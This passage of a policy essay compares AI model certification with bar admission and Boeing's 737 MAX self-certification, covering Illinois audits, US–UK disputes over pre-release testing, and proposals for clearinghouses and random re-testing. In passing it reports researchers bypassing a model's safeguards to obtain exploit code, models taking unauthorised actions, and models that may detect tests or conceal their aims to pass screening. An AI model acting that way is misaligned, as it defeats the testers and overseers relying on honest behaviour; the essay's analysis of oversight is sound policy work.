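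Even METR might have trouble qualifying as an auditor, because a court could see its free use of developers' models as a financial interest rather than an ordinary working tool. An Illinois auditor would also have to report conflicts such as Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's staff. That rule is sensible because the same people often work for both developers and their assessors.

The state does not approve auditors either. They must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or hiring experts in frontier AI safety, but the developer is the first to judge whether they do. The penalties apply to the developer, so an auditor who signed a careless report would not be fined under the Act. There is a similar gap in the oversight of law school accreditors, but the federal education department at least decides which ones to recognise.

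Few organisations could do these audits. Latham & Watkins expects the requirements to limit the choice of auditors significantly in the short term, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. A developer would have trouble replacing a strict auditor in such a small market, which helps protect the auditor's position. But a few firms' blind spots could affect every developer's audit.

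Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that the government should provide the checks at first, because an independent private market does not yet exist. Approved private firms could take over gradually. This order seems better than Illinois's, which creates demand for auditors without ensuring that good ones will be available by 2028.

Government examiners have problems too. The NSA helps set the standard for a covered model, and its director decides which models meet it. If the tests are badly designed, nobody outside government can notice. Bar examiners in most states also set and mark an exam, but candidates see the questions, courts hear complaints and researchers compare results across states.

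### A clearinghouse for audits

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a proposal to break the financial link between developers and auditors. A federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies. Developers that joined would pay fees to support the system. An auditor would no longer have to please a company to win its next contract, just as a bar examination grader doesn't depend on the candidate for work.

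The proposal is based on comparisons with other industries. Drug companies, for example, cannot approve their own medicines, and accredited outsiders audit the accounts of public companies. But the proposal overstates the contrast when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The UK AI Security Institute also evaluates models, and it is neither a developer nor a vendor selected by one.

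Because the fees are opt-in, a cautious developer might join while a reckless one stayed out, and the companies that paid would fund a system that benefited everyone. Compulsory fees would solve this problem but would need a law. Accreditation could also worsen the shortage of auditors by keeping new firms out, which is presumably why the proposal includes money to help them start.

The risk of capture would also remain. If three or four developers supplied most of the budget, they could threaten to leave whenever the clearinghouse became too strict. Politicians could also interfere. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan pressure, yet its clearinghouse would operate under direct government oversight. Even so, assigning auditors neutrally is clearly better than letting each company choose its own, and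 Illinois could have adopted this without waiting for a federal body.

### Research centres as assessors

A second proposal addresses the NSA's double role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) suggests that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term work for government agencies. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't need money from AI developers. Many of their staff already handle classified material. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

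The proposal says the time and money needed for another assessor would be manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is reasonable for money, but time is harder to find if the whole review lasts at most 30 days, unless the centres check the tests in advance and leave the NSA to run them on each model.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The defence department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. Their experts could catch a technical mistake in a test, but might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. They also could not tell the public much about classified tests. The Federation proposes a more limited answer to secrecy, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Companies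 could then at least see why some of them get early access and others don't.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for licensed verifiers and how independent they are from the AI industry. The office would have no stake in a model's release or in defending the tests. But its report would cover the verifiers as a group, so it could easily miss a bad judgement about a particular model.

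## Whose test counts when a model is used in another country?

An Illinois audit or a classified test by the National Security Agency may reassure Americans, but people in Britain and Kenya use the same models and can see little of either check. Their governments are in roughly the same position as Illinois when a new Wisconsin law graduate wants to practice there, but they have fewer ways to keep a model out.

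### How a model crosses a border

Nobody applies for a model's admission to a country, as a lawyer must when she moves to a new state. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company put Claude Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July 2026 after a suspension and made it available to users worldwide the same day. If a government doesn't get access to a model to examine it before release, any action it takes will be against a product its citizens already use.

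It is also hard to admit a model to some places and not others. The suspension began because the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny two models to foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Even an effective ban would only partly protect a country. A lawyer whom Illinois refuses to admit can do little harm to clients there, but a criminal abroad could attack a British hospital using a model that Britain had banned. Britain therefore has an interest in the safety of models that nobody in Britain uses.

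Withdrawing a model is easy only while it runs on computers the developer controls. If the developer publishes the weights, copies stay on other people's machines and no order can bring them back. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to how a copy will behave.

### What a receiving government can do

Most governments trust the developer, usually by default. This costs them nothing, but they learn only what the system card contains. Many American states license experienced lawyers who never took a bar examination, based on their record of practice, but waiting for a record works badly with AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. By the time a country had watched Mythos 5 for three months, the next version would have been out.

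Another choice is to rely on tests by the developer's home government. For most of the strongest models that means the United States, whose voluntary scheme covers only hacking and has a secret threshold. A home government also tests with its own interests in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Those interests may often match Britain's or Kenya's, but neither country can check whether they do.

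A government with enough money and expertise can test models itself. Britain's AISI does this with developers' consent, while the European Union has legal powers to do so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, contrasts the EU's published powers with the secret American criteria. It adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because the office is a regulator. A tester with no power to punish developers may therefore get more access than a regulator, as long as developers remain willing to give it.

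Governments could also agree on a common test, much as most American states now share a bar examination. They have started to do so, but the events of 2026 mostly concerned the more basic question of whether a foreign tester would get access to the model at all.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

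Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them. It said every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, because it wanted to restore the product. But it also reported that CAISI, the testing centre within the same Commerce Department that issued the order, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

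On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic promised American agencies expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

OpenAI came under similar pressure in late June, when the White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

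British testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but their work did not keep the model available in Britain. The model's home government had shown that it could cut off access abroad. A lawyer's home state has no equivalent power. Illinois can refuse a Wisconsin lawyer, but Wisconsin can't stop her from applying or stop Illinois from examining her.

### The dispute over who tests first

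Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the previous week.

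On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Until then, this had looked like a company skipping a voluntary test. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic appeared to have complied. Its launch announcement had already said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

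The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever holds it first, and each additional tester makes a leak a little more likely. The claim about consistent policy is harder to assess, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The claim would be true if American agencies had finished with that model first.

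Britain argued that the risks "do not stop at national borders", as the Cabinet Office put it, and that no country could deal with them alone. AISI's record supports this, since its testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised actions in August. But Britain, like the United States, also wanted early access so that it could repair its own computers first, and the two governments were partly competing over this. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later set up a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and said two pilots using frontier AI had found more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

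The order of testing matters more because time is short. If AISI has to wait for the American review, which can take up to 30 days, the developer must either delay the release or go ahead without the British results. AISI can still test a model after its release, as it could with the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models that the companies launched on 22 September. But by then users are already exposed to any fault it finds.

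The United States soon backed down. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its access. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

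Access resumed for at least one important model, Mythos 5.2, and on 2 December UK AISI published findings from its tests of a pre-release version. The findings don't show whether American agencies had the model first, which was all the White House had originally asked for. AISI now needs consent from the developer's home government as well as from the developer.

### Recognition inside the United States

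American states face a milder version of the problem, because none of them can hide a model from the others. Their concern is whether a developer that meets one set of rules should also have to meet another.

Illinois's SB 315 accepts compliance with equivalent federal standards. California's SB 53 does so only for reports of serious incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then meet the state's requirement by declaring that it will follow the federal rule and doing so.

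These clauses have little to apply to so far. The federal hacking tests would be a strange substitute for an Illinois audit of a company's procedures. The annual federal audit in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be a much closer match, but the bill would override the state audit, so Illinois would not have to decide whether the two were equivalent.

OpenAI supports matching state laws as a route to a national standard. If enough states pass the same text, a developer can write one framework and one set of reports for the whole country without waiting for Congress. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, the company asked for a more generous rule, under which the state would treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. That would have been very loose recognition, since a developer could qualify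 by agreeing to let CAISI test a model, whatever CAISI found.

Matching laws work well where the rules differ only in strictness. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, so a company that meets it will also meet California's, and neither state has to recognise the other's rules. Matching laws are less useful where the rules differ in kind, as an Illinois audit and a European outside test do.

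States may also copy whichever text developers find easiest to accept. A national standard based on California's and New York's laws would leave out Illinois's audit. OpenAI's support is therefore good evidence that matching laws would be convenient, but weaker evidence that they would be strict enough.

### Testing the same model together

Even with matching laws, governments would have to trust each other's measurements before they could recognize each other's tests. The main attempt to build that trust is an international network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

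American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a document. Their main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results.

Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also compared an AI grader's judgements with people's and found that its reliability varied.

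A third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores. The network has produced useful warnings about why testers disagree, but not a reliable measure of agreement that governments could use when deciding whether to accept each other's results. The first two exercises also avoided the hardest diplomatic problem, getting permission to test a model, because they used open-weight models, which any institute can download without asking a developer or a foreign government.

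Two competent testers could easily disagree about the same model. In April 2026, AISI found that an early version of Mythos could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, which no model had done before. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If its true success rate was 30%, a second institute that made only two attempts would have a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of seeing no success, and might report that the model lacked the ability.

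If those two institutes then reached different verdicts, their governments couldn't tell whether the institutes disagreed about acceptable risk or had just run the test a different number of times. So countries first need a shared method that fixes the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the version under test. They could then accept each other's measurements and still set their own limits, as states do with portable bar scores.

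Some of the groundwork is under way. In May 2026, AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute and work with it on best practice in evaluation. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety the following month. AISI has also published parts of the software it uses for its tests, which should make it easier for another institute to repeat them exactly.

### Countries without a testing body

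Most countries can't afford anything like AISI, and few have a market large enough to make a developer submit a model for testing. They can share a testing body instead. The EU's AI Office acts for all the member states, so Malta doesn't need its own laboratory to benefit from a test. African or South-East Asian countries could form similar bodies, though a regional tester without the EU's buying power would probably depend on developers' goodwill.

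A small country can also do some useful, inexpensive testing of its own. The network's second exercise suggests that a good result in English is weak evidence about a model's safeguards in Kiswahili, and Kenyan testers are better placed than British ones to check. A few people with published software and ordinary customer access could test models in local languages and on local scams, and leave testing for biological weapons risks to larger institutes, much as New York adds its own law test to the common bar examination.

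Governments are also customers, so a health ministry buying an AI service could require the developer to hand over the test results it has already given to other governments, in confidence if necessary. A single small contract wouldn't persuade a developer to share secrets, but the same clause in several countries' contracts might. None of this would protect a country from losing a model altogether. RUSI points out that the June order showed the United States could cut off allied users overnight.

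### Chinese open-weight models

Downloadable models are an obvious safeguard against that, and many of the best are Chinese. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. It expects American restrictions to lead more countries to adopt such models. That is plausible, although Qwen and DeepSeek are also cheap and easy to adapt, and would have been popular without any export order.

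Open weights also solve the access problem for testers. An institute can examine the model for as long as it likes, and others can check its results on an identical copy. A small country's testers would have the same access to DeepSeek's models as CAISI has.

But they would get that access only after publication, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. A government could tell its own agencies not to use the model and regulate companies that offer it to the public. It couldn't remove copies that criminals already had, and the developer couldn't cut off a user who misused one. A test before publication would therefore be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, but foreign governments are even less likely to get such a test from a Chinese developer than from an American one.

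Governments get some warning because models that anyone can download lag behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figures hold, a hacking ability that testers find in a closed model in September could appear in a downloadable model between January and April. Governments that learn of it in September can spend those months repairing their systems, but those that rely on published reports may hear of it much later.

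## Can a developer's certificate ever replace an outside test?

A country with no testers of its own already accepts developers' certificates in place of outside tests because it has few alternatives. Wisconsin chooses to accept diplomas from its two law schools in place of the bar exam, and a country that makes a similar choice about AI needs a better reason. People in government and industry have offered several, though few of them want developers to go without oversight, and the largest developers don't ask for that either. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that their leaders were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. People disagree about whether outside tests should be compulsory and how much of the testing a regulator can safely leave to the developer.

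### Why a government might accept the certificate

The best reason to let a developer's certificate replace an outside test is that developers know their models better than anyone else. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that developers "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". They say this is why the law trusts companies to design their own risk management, while public bodies check the companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so it is also hard to keep the expertise outside the companies.

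Developers know their models better than outsiders do, which is a good reason to use their tests, though a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as passing. Wisconsin's law professors know their students far better than a bar examiner could, but the state's supreme court still decides which kinds of course qualify a graduate for a licence.

Outside testers are also slow and scarce. Apollo Research could not reach a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in under two weeks, and a developer that releases a new version every few months cannot wait half a year for each result. But testers are scarce partly because the law doesn't require outside tests, so few organisations will train examiners. Governments can also train some themselves. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) describes a state-backed centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems and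 train researchers. The shortage is a reason to introduce compulsory tests gradually, starting with the worst dangers, rather than to do without them.

Outside testing also creates a risk of leaks, because each outsider who can use an unreleased model or read a company's files might reveal how to get round its safeguards. Aviation law partly addresses this problem. In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of companies that certify their own airliners. Under the terms in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the panel could enter company premises and inspect unredacted records, but members from outside the federal government had to sign confidentiality agreements first. The June executive order on AI also calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Such terms make leaks less likely, but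 they also limit what the outsiders can tell the public.

Fixed tests go stale, as SWE-bench Verified did. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", but add that delay could expose society to serious risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited the same rapid progress but asked for more outside testing. In a July essay that Rubio-Licht quotes, he called for a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach under an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers. Hassabis has the better argument, because developers' own tests go stale too, including Anthropic's tests of automated research. The problem therefore doesn't favor internal certificates, but it is a reason to keep particular test questions out of statutes and let an examiner replace them.

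Compulsory testing could also protect large companies from small ones. New York City's bar association stood to gain in a similar way from a written examination in the 1870s. According to Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, objected to the audit in Illinois's SB 315 but said "everything else is defensible". Critics told the same outlet that the law creates barriers for startups. That complaint is weak because the audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The federal testing framework is a better example. According to Masnick (2026), in *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You What’s In It*, the White House gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others an overview of the secret rules, while companies it hadn't invited had to guess. Publishing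 the criteria would remove much of the advantage, though a large company could still afford a test more easily.

Opponents of compulsory tests also fear that the tests would turn into licensing, with officials free to refuse a model for political reasons. The executive order states that it authorises no licensing requirement. Yet ten days after signing it, the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of Fable 5, with no licensing system in place and no published standard that the company could show it had met. A compulsory test with public criteria and a right of appeal might leave developers less exposed to political decisions than they are now.

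Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has a more practical objection. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests because Britain, acting alone, might lose access to models developed overseas. That would be serious for a country that builds few frontier models. Europe's experience is only partly reassuring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed an EU code that provides for external evaluation, but the code has generous exceptions and the EU is a much bigger market than Britain. Reynolds's argument is strongest against a medium-sized country acting alone, and would be much weaker if several such countries demanded the same test together.

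### Why the certificate may not be enough

A developer earns money when its model passes. The Federation of American Scientists argues in its clearinghouse proposal that nobody would rely on a carmaker's own assessment of a car's safety, or give a child a toy that only its manufacturer had certified. Concern for its reputation and the threat of lawsuits give a developer reason to certify carefully, but mainly against faults that customers notice or courts can trace.

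The conflict of interest can do harm even when the developer is honest. Most safety decisions are clear-cut, and a developer will get those right, as an outsider would. In a close case, such as whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, an honest company can find a respectable reason to prefer the convenient answer. If it does so every time, its certificates will be least reliable for the models that most need checking.

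Outsiders also cannot see what a company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification, points out that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. A system card could be true in every sentence and still omit the test with the worst result. Longer cards would not solve this, because readers cannot ask about a test they do not know was run.

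An outside assessor doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can strongly influence when it happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The paper therefore proposes AI Assurance Levels, a standard scale that would show what readers must assume to trust a given audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The danger is real because a tester who sees only what the developer selects may add nothing except a reputable name, and the public would then trust the result more than it would trust a plain company statement.

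The third objection is about consent. A client chooses her lawyer, even if badly, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack did not choose the developer or agree to its thresholds. Elected officials tend to describe protecting such people as their own duty. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said on signing SB 315 that "we must protect our people from the dangers of AI". Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

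Consent is a strong argument for letting a public body decide whose certificate counts. It doesn't settle whether that body should require an outside test, since Wisconsin's supreme court is a public body and chose to accept diplomas instead of requiring the bar exam. One country's test also can't satisfy the need for consent everywhere, because a Kenyan harmed by a model had no more say over an auditor in Illinois than over the company that hired the auditor.

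### How a model differs from a law graduate

Some of the evidence on diploma privilege does not carry over from lawyers to models. The most important difference is that a single mistake can do more harm with a model. A bad lawyer harms her own clients, and a court can suspend or disbar her. A model may run in millions of copies at once, so the same fault can appear wherever the same circumstances do. A developer that releases one model therefore takes one large risk, while Wisconsin took 416 mostly small ones when it licensed 416 people by diploma in 2025.

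This difference greatly strengthens the case for outside testing. The bar examination appears to prevent only a little misconduct, which may not justify its cost to graduates and clients. An outside test of a model could catch faults just as rarely and still be worth having if one of those faults would have helped someone start an epidemic, because a disciplinary hearing afterwards could not undo the harm.

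Some faults, however, are easier to correct in a model than in a lawyer. OpenAI fixed the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while many lawyers in the Wisconsin disciplinary cases had been practising for decades. If a model that runs on the developer's own computers gives poor legal advice, quick repair after release may reasonably replace a long test beforehand. This does not hold for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair other people's copies.

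Models also change after release, whereas a lawyer knows roughly as much contract law a month after the bar examination as she did on the day. A single outside examination is therefore worth less for a model than for a graduate. The developer's certificate loses value for the same reason. This is a reason to test models repeatedly, and the developer is better placed than an outside examiner to run the routine tests.

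Law schools can build up a record because they certify hundreds of broadly similar people. Rozema could compare sanctions over 25 years. A developer certifies a few models, each meant to be more capable than the last. To be 95% confident that no more than one in 20 of a developer's certified models was unsafe, a government would need to see 59 releases in a row without a failure, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, or about one every eleven weeks. At that pace, 59 releases would take about twelve years. The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every failure, and that the first model was a good guide to the fifty-ninth. A clean record alone therefore can't justify accepting a developer's certificate any time soon.

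Lawyers broadly agree on what the bar examination should cover, such as contracts and evidence, but AI safety researchers disagree about how to measure deception or what score should worry them. This weakens the case for a compulsory pass mark, because an outside examiner might block harmless models and pass a dangerous one. But the developer does not know the right list of tests either, so having a second organisation draw up its own list makes it less likely that a danger goes untested.

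An outside examiner can test an exact copy of the model the developer tested, run it thousands of times and let a third party repeat the work, which no bar examiner could do with a graduate. For skills such as hacking, this makes outside tests easier to check than the bar examination. Copying helps much less with tests of conduct, because every copy may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

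### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federation of American Scientists lists aircraft among the products that face independent testing and certification, but in the United States the manufacturer's employees do much of that work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises companies such as Boeing to run units whose members act for the agency but are paid by the company. This is the closest large-scale example of a regulator accepting a company's certificate for a dangerous product.

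Aircraft certification uses several certificates, which involve different amounts of trust. In *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Elias (2021) explains that a type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to build it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. A new frontier model resembles a new aircraft design. Its copies are identical, so developers have no real equivalent of checking each aircraft as it leaves the factory.

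The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. The FAA approved the design in March 2017. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

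The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what the certifiers knew. Democratic staff wrote the report in severe language, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own records. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee who was supposed to represent the FAA accepted the plan.

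In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. No rule required Boeing to disclose the result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

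The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, viewed delegation more favorably in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and found that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with the MAX. It knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and some of its engineers had limited experience of the relevant technology. Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive during certification without consistently updating the safety documents.

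The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An Illinois-style audit that checked only whether Boeing had followed the rules might well have found no problems.

The FAA failed as well as Boeing. The House report describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts and siding with the company. Before the crashes, three unions representing FAA certification staff (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) had objected in *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* to a plan to cut the share of certification resources devoted to direct involvement from about 40% to 15%. An outside examiner provides little protection if it has too few experts or its managers don't listen to them.

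An official international committee of outside safety experts defended delegation and opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" the FAA's system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee pointed out that the United States had recorded only one airline passenger death in more than ten years. That record is good evidence that delegation can work for a mature technology, whose engineers can learn from decades of accident reports, but much weaker evidence that it would work for AI, which has no such history.

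Congress had been moving towards more delegation before the crashes. A law of 5 October 2018 required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual unless a limit was needed for safety. The Lion Air crash came 24 days later. The FAA had approved the MAX the year before, so the law could not have caused the crash, but Congress repealed the requirement in December 2020.

In the 2020 act, Congress tried to make manufacturers' certifiers more independent while keeping them inside the company. The act banned managers from putting undue pressure on certifiers and allowed fines for supervisors who do, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. It also gave the FAA more say over which individuals may certify on its behalf, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements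 for Aircraft Certification*. The agency must assign advisers to certifiers at the largest manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the manufacturer may stop them from talking to each other. The FAA must also audit each company's unit at least once every seven years, but an AI developer might replace its best model thirty times in that period.

Safety staff at AI developers have no comparable public role. They may be as conscientious as Boeing's engineers, but they represent their employer, and no regulator approves their appointment. A government that accepted a developer's certificate today would be delegating more than the FAA did, with less supervision.

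The reformed system is more careful, but it can be very slow. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. The agency had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other new or safety-critical features. AI regulators could also review the newest and most dangerous features themselves, but they would have to finish in weeks. Few customers would want a ten-year-old AI model, whereas airlines still want an aircraft after that long.

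### Self-certification by approved developers

A regulator could approve certain developers and then accept their certificates, much as the FAA does with Boeing. In 2020 Utah could limit its bar examination waiver to graduates of law schools with a pass rate of at least 86% because the schools' earlier graduates had taken an examination that the schools did not run. No developer has a comparable record of outside test results, so a regulator would have to either collect several years of results first or approve companies based on their paperwork.

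The regulator must also be able to withdraw approval. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and began to relax the restriction in 2025 (FAA, 2025). Boeing could still deliver aircraft because government inspectors issued the certificates instead. A government without enough testers would have to choose between leaving a careless developer's approval in place and halting the releases of one of the few companies at the frontier. Most governments would probably hesitate to withdraw approval, and the developer would know that.

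This design would work only if the regulator could take over a developer's testing at short notice. The employees who sign the certificates would also need legal protection from their managers and a direct line to the regulator. The developer would have to report unfavourable results even when no specific rule required it, a duty that would have covered Boeing's simulator test.

### Outside tests above a risk threshold

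Alternatively, a government could accept the developer's certificate for most models and reserve outside tests for the most dangerous. The executive order takes roughly this approach to hacking ability, on a voluntary basis. Limiting outside tests in this way makes good use of scarce examiners, because many releases are modest updates.

The weak point is deciding which models fall above the threshold. Boeing's description of MCAS shows the risk of letting the company decide. The House committee concluded that Boeing should have classified MCAS as safety-critical, which would have attracted more attention from the FAA. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to call a new model an update. The EU code's exception for models similar to earlier ones carries this risk.

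Training computation is harder to disguise, but it is a crude guide to danger. It would be better for outside testers to screen every large model briefly, then fully examine those with worrying results. This would work only if the screening detected dangerous models, as it probably would for many whose danger was skill at hacking or biology. But a model that concealed its aims would pass the screening, so misalignment needs another trigger for the full examination, such as a large jump in general ability. The threshold would also have to fall as testers learned about new dangers, and the developer could not be allowed to veto lowering it.

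### Random re-testing

A regulator could also accept every certificate and re-test a random sample. Suppose it tests a quarter of a developer's releases and catches 60% of the faults that the developer has missed or hidden. The chance of catching a given faulty model is then 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. If the developer gains $100 million by releasing that model on time, a fine alone would have to exceed about $667 million to make the release unprofitable on average, whereas the largest fine under the Illinois act is $3 million.

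Random checks could therefore deter a careless developer only if the penalties were enormous or getting caught would drive away many customers. They cannot deter honest mistakes, because the developer doesn't know it is taking a risk. They can still show how often such mistakes happen, which nobody currently knows.

The sampling has to be unpredictable, and the examiner has to get the same version as the public. Testing through ordinary customer accounts would help with both, because the developer could not easily prepare a special version and the model's inputs would contain fewer signs of a test. Re-testing after release works for faults that a developer can fix before they do much damage. For weapons risks or models with downloadable weights, the regulator would have to draw its sample before release and delay the release of the chosen models until it had finished testing them.

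### Trust based on past agreement

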